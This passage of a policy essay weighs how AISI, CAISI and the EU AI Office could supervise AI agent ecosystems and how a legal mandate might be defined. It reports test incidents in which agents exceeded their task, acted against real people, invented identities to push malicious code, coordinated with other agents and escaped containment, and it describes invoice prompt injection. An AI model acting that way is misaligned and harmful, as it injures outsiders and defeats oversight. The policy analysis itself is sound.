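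The SEC knows how to supervise such bodies, though Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber and biological threats. It can still influence AI safety through publicly traded companies. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the exchange, itself a self-regulatory organisation, has asked the SEC to approve standards that would require yearly independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards. Such standards could miss a private company, even one that ran a million agents.

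Thomas would instead build the public regulator around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre already evaluates frontier models, but Congress would have to give it the power to approve rules, hear appeals and punish companies.

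## The case for building on AI safety and security institutes

Testing a frontier model takes rare skills and the cooperation of the laboratory that built it. A few government institutes already have both, which is the main reason to give them more powers instead of creating a new body. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Even if it spent its whole budget on their salaries, they would earn less on average than the $1 million that Thomas says a good AI engineer costs. A public body can therefore recruit such people for less, probably because few other employers let staff examine unreleased models from several rival laboratories.

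In December 2025 the British government said AISI had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. A new agency would need years to build the same experience.

### What the institutes may do now

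AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. According to its website, it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though the minister for AI now works in the Cabinet Office. No statute created it, so ministers can change its task without asking Parliament. It has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For some tests, the developers let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what a model can do.

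The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025. It started with far less money than AISI; Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, it and AISI jointly tested models from both companies before release. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

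Neither institute can force a laboratory to cooperate. If one refuses, the institutes can wait until the model is on sale and test the version that any customer can buy, with its filters in place. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

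Such a disagreement may already have happened. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let people extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this account, and replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies and regulators on precautions.

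### The December test

AISI's best recent demonstration of skill is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the American security firm SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the fictional company as doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for corporate systems, management and research. Each AI model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone. AISI gave it no instructions on how to do so.

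AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not planted a weakness for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Only in April had a model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the Windows security features. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms, whereas a bank's security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed these conditions itself, which counts in its favour as a tester. The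 test is strong evidence that a public institute can measure the most advanced models if their developers cooperate.

### A test that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an earlier test, in July, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a cyber security challenge. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

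In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

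AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

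After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber security agency, helped with the changes. By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also said it intended to have METR, a private evaluation group, review the incident, and that the two were still working out the scope.

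AISI deserves credit for its openness, but it decided for itself how serious the incident was, what to fix and when to start again. Parliament has only a limited view of its work. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

These arrangements would be harder to defend if AISI became a supervisor. AISI might have to fine a company for leaving agents unmonitored on the open internet, and the company could reply that AISI had done the same. A law that gave AISI powers over others would need to let an outside body inspect and stop AISI's own tests. The National Cyber Security Centre has the expertise, but it helped design AISI's new precautions and reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it would partly be checking its own work.

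### From one agent to many

Testing one copy of a model can find a fault that all copies share, but it does not show how many banks or hospitals use the model or what its agents would do to one another.

The July incident provides some evidence on that last point. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. This was unplanned and happened on the open internet, unlike the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments. But the agents were all attempting the same puzzle with their filters off, so the incident is little evidence of how often this would happen among agents at work.

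The institutes have done more work on agents than on populations of them:

- AISI has analysed 177,000 tools made for agents, to learn what tasks agents perform.
- It has also run what the government calls the largest exercise yet in attacking agents to find their weaknesses. This found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance, healthcare and customer support, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
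- With other members of the international network of institutes, it has tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud.
- CAISI began an initiative in February 2026 on standards to help agents work together securely.

As of late October, no title on AISI's blog mentioned risks from interacting agents, though some of the institute's research may touch on them.

AISI could adapt its simulated networks to help measure $q$, the chance in Nagaraj and Lee's model that a compromise crosses a link between two agents. It might fill a network with agents from several developers, compromise one agent and count how many others become compromised. At $168 per agent, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack, an experiment with 256 agents would cost about $43,000, which AISI can easily afford. The model's other number, $c$, is how many links a typical agent has. AISI can't measure it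 by simulation, because only agent platforms and their customers know which agents are connected to which.

### What a law would have to add

AISI's agreements are mainly with model developers. To supervise the agent ecosystem, it would also need authority over platforms and some of their customers. The table sets out one way to give it that authority.

| | AISI now | As a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
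| Legal basis | A unit within government | A statute that gives it responsibility for deployed agents as well as models |
| Access | By agreement | A right to test models and to see platforms' records of faults and dependence |
| Confidentiality | Agreements and civil service rules | A legal duty not to disclose trade secrets, with penalties for leaks |
| Appeal | Not needed, since it gives no orders | A fast hearing before a tribunal, with urgent orders in force meanwhile |
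| Sanctions | None | Fines for refusing access, and orders to restrict an agent or restore an earlier version |

The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to make AISI an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards for frontier models. It says the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for speeding up the use of AI. For the United States, ControlAI proposes a similar regulator, built on the American institute but outside the Commerce Department, where the bills in Congress would put theirs. Both of ControlAI's proposed regulators would focus on frontier models, so they would need a wider mandate to cover agent platforms.

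British ministers have been noncommittal. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, and a minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The minister in the Lords gave much the same answer in June 2026 when a peer asked for a power to delay or prevent launches. In a letter to the Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, mentioned no bill but kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

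Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would cover platforms as well as laboratories. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government had announced AI security measures in October, including changes to legislation and incident response. The Commons committee's November report still listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment among ten critical gaps.

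The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, but notes a debate over timing because safety standards are still immature. That is a reasonable case for waiting to write detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker one for delaying a right of access, which would help AISI develop better standards.

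### Would laboratories stop cooperating?

Developers have little to fear from AISI now. The minister in the Lords said that they respect it and "that is why it has early access". If AISI could fine developers, they might hand over only what the law required. AISI could then lose informal warnings and early conversations about how developers build their models, which a statute can't easily compel.

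Aviation offers some support for this worry. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report dangerous mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has since received more than two million.

Bank supervision is the best evidence on the other side. An American national bank cannot refuse entry to federal examiners, who can read its loan files and also recommend penalties. Confidentiality rules make this easier for banks to accept. Under federal law, for example, a bank can show its supervisor legally privileged documents and keep the right to withhold them from everyone else.

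A bank, however, needs a licence to operate, while an American laboratory doesn't need British permission to train a model. If Britain threatened to fine it, the laboratory could delay releasing its models there or stop sending them to AISI early. The Commons committee notes that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The comparison with bank examiners is therefore more convincing for CAISI than for AISI.

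A sensible law could combine the two approaches. It could require companies to provide models for testing, report serious faults and disclose which essential services depend on their models. It could also prohibit fines based on voluntary reports of smaller mistakes.

### Letting the institute test and another body decide

A middle course would keep AISI as a tester and give someone else the power to act. The Commons committee holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Part of this arrangement already exists. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told the Lords that AISI helps regulators get the information they need.

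America's National Transportation Safety Board similarly investigates air accidents but cannot order an airline to change anything. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The board can, however, subpoena evidence. An AI institute that only tested systems and never imposed fines would likewise need a legal right of access.

Finding a body that can act on the results is harder. Suppose AISI discovers that hidden text in an invoice can make one company's agents forward it to other agents. AISI could tell the financial regulators, who could restrict those agents in banks, but no sector regulator could order the developer to repair the model. The middle course therefore works only alongside a council or agency with authority over developers and platforms.

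The American government showed in June that a government can decide very quickly. One peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos from anyone who was not a US citizen. Another said the American government had used the laws available to it to act on security flaws. The minister said both models were unavailable worldwide by the time of the debate. For any business whose agents ran on them, the order had the same effect as a fault in the shared model.

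## The case for building on the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can demand access to developers' models, whereas Britain's AISI has to ask for it. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses the Office. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the Office, so a developer answers to one authority for all 27 member states. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists who can formally alert it to a danger.

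Extending an office may also be quicker than founding one. The Commission proposed widening the Office's responsibilities in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) less than eight months later.

### When a model carries systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

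Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument.

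The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This count is the closest the Act comes to measuring how many firms depend on one supplier.

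Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

### From an alert to a fine

Under *Article 90*, only the scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, require a majority of all members to approve an alert, so an expert who spots a danger needs the support of 30 colleagues. The alert must give its reasons, describe the facts, identify a contact at the model's developer and include any other information the panel considers relevant.

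After informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. If it does, the Office must tell the Board about the measures it takes. Article 90 does not require the Commission to explain a decision not to investigate.

An ESRB warning likewise creates no duty to act or explain. But a warning about an AI model would go to authorities that might have no power over its developer, whereas a qualified alert goes directly to the authority that can investigate and fine the developer.

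| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts | The developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the model is in the systemic-risk class and the Commission is investigating its risks |
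| 93 | Tell a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission has been able to use all these powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it "requests" measures, but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

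*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that, to evaluate a model, the Commission can ask for its source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. It must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

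In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Half of Europe's hospitals could come to depend on one model while its developer complied fully with the Act, and the Commission could not use this power in that case.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which is a product built with a model. An agent is a system. Before the amendment, the Office could supervise a system only if one company had developed both the system and its model. It can now also supervise systems whose model was developed by another company in the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The Office is now the only enforcer of the Act for all these systems, with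 some exceptions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these changes took effect on 2 August 2026.

The table shows how the new rules would divide responsibility for five hypothetical agents that all run on one developer's model.

| Agent | Who supervises the agent |
|---|---|
| The developer's own shopping assistant | AI Office |
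| An assistant built into another company's very large search engine | AI Office |
| A purchasing agent from an independent software company | National authority |
| The developer's own agent for keeping a power grid safe | National authority |
| A credit-scoring agent that a bank built for itself | National financial supervisor |

The Office supervises the shared model in all five cases, but the agent only in the first two. Businesses that only use an agent remain under national supervision, even if the agent falls under the Office. The exception for critical infrastructure makes sense for ordinary supervision, because a national regulator knows its country's power grid better than the Office does. But it is a drawback for systemic supervision, because the Office has no direct authority over some of the agents whose failure would matter most.

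Within its remit, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a system off the market after notifying the national authority concerned. It can also make a company that has broken the rules pay the full cost of the investigation. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company within the Office's remit, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

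The same amendment postponed many of the rules the Office would enforce. The requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028. Until then, the main rules the Office can enforce on agents are the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

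### The first months of enforcement

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel during the year before the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten months of that period.

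The panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, and the European Commission allowed no more than three nationals of any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Its listed areas of expertise include "emergent systemic risks", so it may be well placed to study how agents fail together.

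The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models classed as posing systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers in Europe and found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. If several of those companies complained about the same model, their reports could reveal a shared fault early.

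After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, the panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. That day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

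The doubt comes from the Act's exemptions for research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act also exempts most testing before a model goes on sale. But Article 55 covers risks that arise from the development of a systemic-risk model as well as from its use. The Office therefore has a good argument if the escaped model was already on the European market, and a weaker one if it was unreleased.

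The Office has since sent both companies requests for information that include questions from the panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The panel influenced this investigation without a qualified alert; the Commission's account of the panel's work up to 23 November mentions none. As of early December, no fine or order against a model is publicly known.

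The Office may be short of staff for a larger job. In 2025 the Commission said that the Office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. AISI has more than 100 technical staff alone and does not have to enforce a law. The 2026 amendment requires that the Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models were evading human oversight.

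### Does the Act cover agents that fail together?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the Act applies to agents. The Act never defines "agent", but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. How strictly the Act regulates an agent depends on what the agent does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings has only transparency duties, even if both run on the same model.

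A company that builds agents on another company's model usually doesn't have the duties of a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on those duties only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally. A platform that only lightly adapts a model could therefore run a million agents on it and have no duty to assess systemic risk.

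The Act fits best when many agents share one frontier model. The developer has to assess risks from the model's use, and the Office can examine the model and order changes. But a developer could dispute whether the Act's definition of systemic risk covers an ordinary fault, such as the earlier example of an update that makes thousands of agents order the wrong goods. A much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the developer might argue that the risk is not "specific" to advanced capabilities. The Commission could reply that so many firms would rely on the model only because it is so capable. The Commission's reading seems more faithful to the Act's purpose, but no court has ruled on it.

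A cascade among agents that run on small models is much harder to fit into the Act. Suppose 12 software companies sell agents that manage orders between manufacturers and suppliers. Each company runs its agents on its own small model, well below the computing threshold, and has 8,000 business customers in the EU. A forged notice causes one company's agents to cancel their orders. They inform their suppliers' agents, which cancel orders of their own, and the cancellations spread among the 96,000 firms.

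None of these models has frontier-level capabilities or reaches 10,000 business users. Managing orders is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. The panel would struggle even to write an alert, because it would have to identify the model that posed the risk and a contact at its developer. Each company could truthfully reply that its agents had behaved reasonably, given the messages they received.

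Supporters of a broader reading can point to recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text. Under it, developers should consider the effects of interaction and tool use, and the risk that one event could start a chain reaction affecting a whole city or field of activity. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear rules, but a recital cannot override the definition in Article 3. Recital 110 therefore helps their case most when a frontier model takes part in the chain reaction. If a frontier model had sent the forged notice, for example, the Office could investigate that model, but not the other companies' agents.

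In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code goes somewhat further than the Act. Its safety chapter lists interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk and mentions collusion, conflict and coordination failures. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The panel discussed much the same subjects when it planned its first work in November.

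The code also has each developer assess only its own models. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on the code's eighth commitment, describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. All four belong to people within one company. Anthropic could test how its own agents behave in a group, but it could not make OpenAI share records of a failure that involved both companies' agents.

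As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents, and the Commission's help desk called its own views on the subject "only preliminary". They also quote the Future Society, a policy research group, which expected the Act's technical standards to fall short on risks from agents. Much of the earlier legal scholarship they review finds that the Act's assumptions of separate products, stable risks and fixed roles hold less well when agents adapt and delegate work to one another.

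Their advice is mainly for companies that want to comply, but part of it would also be useful to a systemic supervisor. They argue that a company's most basic task is to make a complete inventory of what its agent can do, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The Act doesn't require anyone to combine these inventories, but if the Office could do so, it could start to estimate how many links a typical agent has, which AISI's simulations cannot reveal.

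### What would need to change

The Commission could make some improvements without new legislation. It can amend the classification thresholds and the criteria in Annex XIII unless the Parliament or the member states object. For example, it could lower the threshold for the presumption from 10,000 business users to 5,000, which would cover all 12 companies in the ordering example. It could also add a criterion for the number of other agents that a model's agents deal with. It could then designate some widely used models with modest capabilities, although their developers might argue in court that it had stretched a definition that is about advanced capabilities.

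Supervising the whole agent ecosystem would require a further amendment. It would have to give agent platforms their own duties, let the panel issue an alert about a group of models or a pattern of behaviour, and require the Commission to respond. It would also have to extend the definition of systemic risk to failures that come from shared dependence and interaction, whatever the capabilities of each model. The Commission cannot change that definition itself, so the Parliament and the member states would have to agree on new wording.

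## Whether the law can define what the supervisor must protect

A law would have to state what any supervisor of the agent ecosystem must protect. Lawyers call this the supervisor's mandate. Suppose the law requires the supervisor to keep essential services running and lets it suspend an AI agent when necessary for that goal. This mandate sets priorities, so the staff would study hospitals before hotels. It also limits their power, because they could not suspend an agent that threatens no essential service. If a company sued over a suspension, the court would use the mandate to decide whether the suspension was lawful.

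*A Macroprudential Mandate* (2020), which deals with the same problem in finance, adds that a mandate justifies giving the authority powers, protects its independence and gives a benchmark for judging its work. A mandate to "promote the stability of the agent ecosystem" would do little of this unless people could agree on what stability meant.

### What finance and electricity can point to

Financial authorities define stability mainly through services. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability* describes a stable system as one that can still meet the demand for services such as credit and payments after a shock. *Building an Effective Financial Stability Policy Framework* (Demekas, 2019) explains that the definition used by international bodies has three parts: financial services must be disrupted, the disruption must come from damage to the financial system, and it must be capable of seriously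 harming the wider economy. A robbery that closes one bank branch does not meet the third condition.

Demekas still finds this definition hard to use. A central bank can compare inflation with its target every month, but nobody can observe systemic risk directly, and no theory connects all the shocks that might cause a crisis.

The definition for electricity is more precise because engineers can measure the state of a grid. Section 215 of the U.S. Federal Power Act defines reliable operation as running the grid within its limits so that "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures of such system will not occur" after a sudden disturbance or an unexpected equipment failure. Instability means that voltages or generators drift away from normal and do not recover. In an uncontrolled separation, the grid splits in ways its operators did not plan. In a cascade, each failure causes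 the next, as in the August 2003 blackout.

The definition also limits the regulators. FERC distinguishes reliable operation from having enough electricity to meet demand. NERC must assess both, but it can enforce standards only for the first. For example, NERC can make a company protect an existing power plant against cold, but neither NERC nor FERC can use section 215 to order a company to build a new one. The mandate also excludes local distribution lines.

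The nearest equivalent for agents is $\beta$, the measure of contagion in Nagaraj and Lee's model, which a law could in principle require the supervisor to keep below 1. Even if someone managed to measure it, keeping it below 1 would not protect against shared faults. If agents never communicated, $\beta$ would be zero, but one bad update could still stop them all.

A definition based on services is more promising, but it has to name the services. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* says that a systemic risk always depends on a particular domain or on several overlapping domains. On that view, the agent ecosystem has no general form of stability that a supervisor could protect without considering what the agents are used for.

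Naming the services would also make clear whom the law is meant to help. The legal scholar Hilary Allen points out in *Putting the "Financial Stability" in Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2015) that the FSOC's mandate mentions financial companies and the financial system but not the wider economy. One could therefore read it as protecting finance for its own sake. A mandate to protect the "stability of the agent ecosystem" could be misread in the same way. A platform could argue that the supervisor should keep its agents running even when patients would be safer if the hospital switched them off.

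### Three draft mandates and three failures

Three short mandates show how much depends on the wording:

- Keep essential services running when AI agents fail.
- Prevent failures of AI agents from spreading across firms.
- Keep populations of AI agents under human control.

The three test cases are hypothetical. In the first, an update to a shared model makes scheduling agents at 200 hospitals cancel follow-up appointments. In the second, the agents that set prices for a city's hotels learn that cutting prices only leads rivals to do the same, so they all keep prices 10% above the competitive level without any agreement. In the third, hidden instructions in an invoice make a furniture maker's purchasing agent send customer records to a criminal and forward the invoice to its suppliers' agents. The attack reaches 3,000 small firms within a week.

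| | Hospital scheduling | Hotel prices | Spreading attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep services running | Covered | Missed | Covered only if it threatens an essential service |
| Prevent spread across firms | Doubtful | Missed | Covered |
| Keep agents under human control | Probably missed | Doubtful | Depends on whose control counts |

The developer in the hospital case could argue that the failure did not spread across firms, even though it looks as if it obviously did. All 200 hospitals received the fault from the same source, and none passed it to another. Adding "or from striking many firms at once" would close this gap.

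The human-control mandate does badly here for a different reason. If staff notice the cancellations and switch off the agents within an hour, people have been in control throughout, but 200 hospitals now have no scheduling system.

None of the drafts deals well with the hotels. Rooms are still available, no agent has malfunctioned, and any manager can lower a price. A supervisor could claim that people have lost control because nobody chose the overall result, but that is also true of ordinary markets, so the claim would let it intervene almost anywhere. Competition law is the better place for this problem, though it may need changing because it generally requires some agreement or contact between the firms.

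The spreading attack shows the weakness of protecting only essential services. The supervisor might be unable to act while the attack spread through thousands of furniture makers, until it threatened a hospital. A mandate about spread would let the supervisor act when the second firm was infected, but it would also cover a minor fault shared by three bakeries, so the law would need to set a minimum size for the incidents it covers. The human-control mandate is flawed because the criminal controlling the infected agents is also a human. The law would have to refer to control by the people responsible for the agents.

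A better mandate would combine the first two drafts and borrow the three-part structure of the financial definition. The supervisor would have to reduce the risk that agents, or the models and platforms they share, fail across many firms and seriously interrupt a listed service, whether the fault spreads or appears everywhere at once. This covers the hospitals, and it covers the attack as soon as the supervisor can show a serious risk to a listed service. That might be early if some of the infected suppliers also sell to hospitals.

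People who worry most about losing control of AI would find this too narrow, since agents could escape their owners' control without interrupting any service on the list. That danger arguably belongs in a law on frontier models, under which one escaped model is enough to justify action. The supervisor could still require working off switches, but as a way to protect services.

### Naming harms or trusting judgement

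Allen thinks a vague mandate weakens a supervisor. Dodd-Frank does not define "financial stability", so companies can challenge the FSOC's view of it through lobbying or in court. Fear of losing in court may also make the council timid. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects to the same "ill-defined mandate" because it considers the council too powerful. Both criticisms could be right, since a vague mandate may give a supervisor broad formal powers but make its decisions hard to defend when a company sues.

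A court case soon gave Allen's argument some support. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the FSOC's designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. Although the statute does not mention those costs, the judge found a duty to consider them in the catch-all at the end of its list of factors. But the judge also faulted the council for departing from its own published guidance, which a better definition in the statute would not have prevented.

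In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, which made unclear wording riskier for agencies. If Congress left "stability" undefined, a judge could decide what it meant, unless Congress expressly authorized the supervisor to define it.

Allen also complains that the FSOC and its research office, the OFR, defined stability inconsistently, since only the FSOC's definition included the ability to absorb shocks. This example is weak because the OFR's definition required the financial system to perform its basic tasks "even under stress".

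The BIS's *Central bank governance and financial stability* (2011) makes the best case for leaving room for judgement. Crises are rare and hard to predict, so a precise objective may rule out the action that turns out to be needed. Officials might have to consult lawyers when they should be acting. A promise to ensure stability could also encourage companies to take more risk, because they would expect the authorities to rescue them.

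Agents make it harder to predict what the law must cover. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic acts already does not cover thousands of agents ordering the wrong goods. Reed and colleagues add that agents which moderate online content could all converge on the same mistaken view of what people may say. All three draft mandates would probably miss this, because posts would keep appearing, no fault would pass between companies, and staff could overrule any single decision.

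Legislators do not have to settle every detail in the statute. The BIS suggests putting the main goal in law and explaining it in a document that is easier to change. In Britain, for example, the Treasury sends the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee a remit letter at least once a year. A law on agents could similarly list hospitals, payments, electricity and telecoms as services to protect, and let a minister add others with Parliament's approval. The minister should not be able to remove a service as easily, because a company with friends in government could then lobby its way out of supervision.

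Demekas offers two ways to make an uncertain goal usable. The authorities can publish how much risk they will tolerate, even if the figure is somewhat arbitrary, and an outside body can regularly make them defend their decisions. The Federal Reserve's stress tests do something like the first by specifying how severe a recession banks must be able to survive. British financial regulators also make banks set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service.

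For agents, the rule might be that no fault in one model may stop more than 5% of a country's hospital appointments for longer than a day. Suppose one model schedules 30% of appointments, and the hospitals responsible for half of those can switch to another method within a day. A fault could still stop the other 15% for longer than a day, so the supervisor would have to arrange a fallback for at least another 10% of the country's appointments. A court could check that reasoning much more easily than a claim that the ecosystem had become unstable. Demekas warns that such measures can create false security in finance, and the same danger applies to agents, because a system that meets the standard may still fail in a way that nobody thought to measure.

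### Growth and competition

A supervisor with no goal except stability could achieve it by banning agents. Supporters of secondary aims want the law to make the supervisor also consider what people would lose from a ban. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has such an aim. It must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment, subject to its main objective of protecting financial stability.

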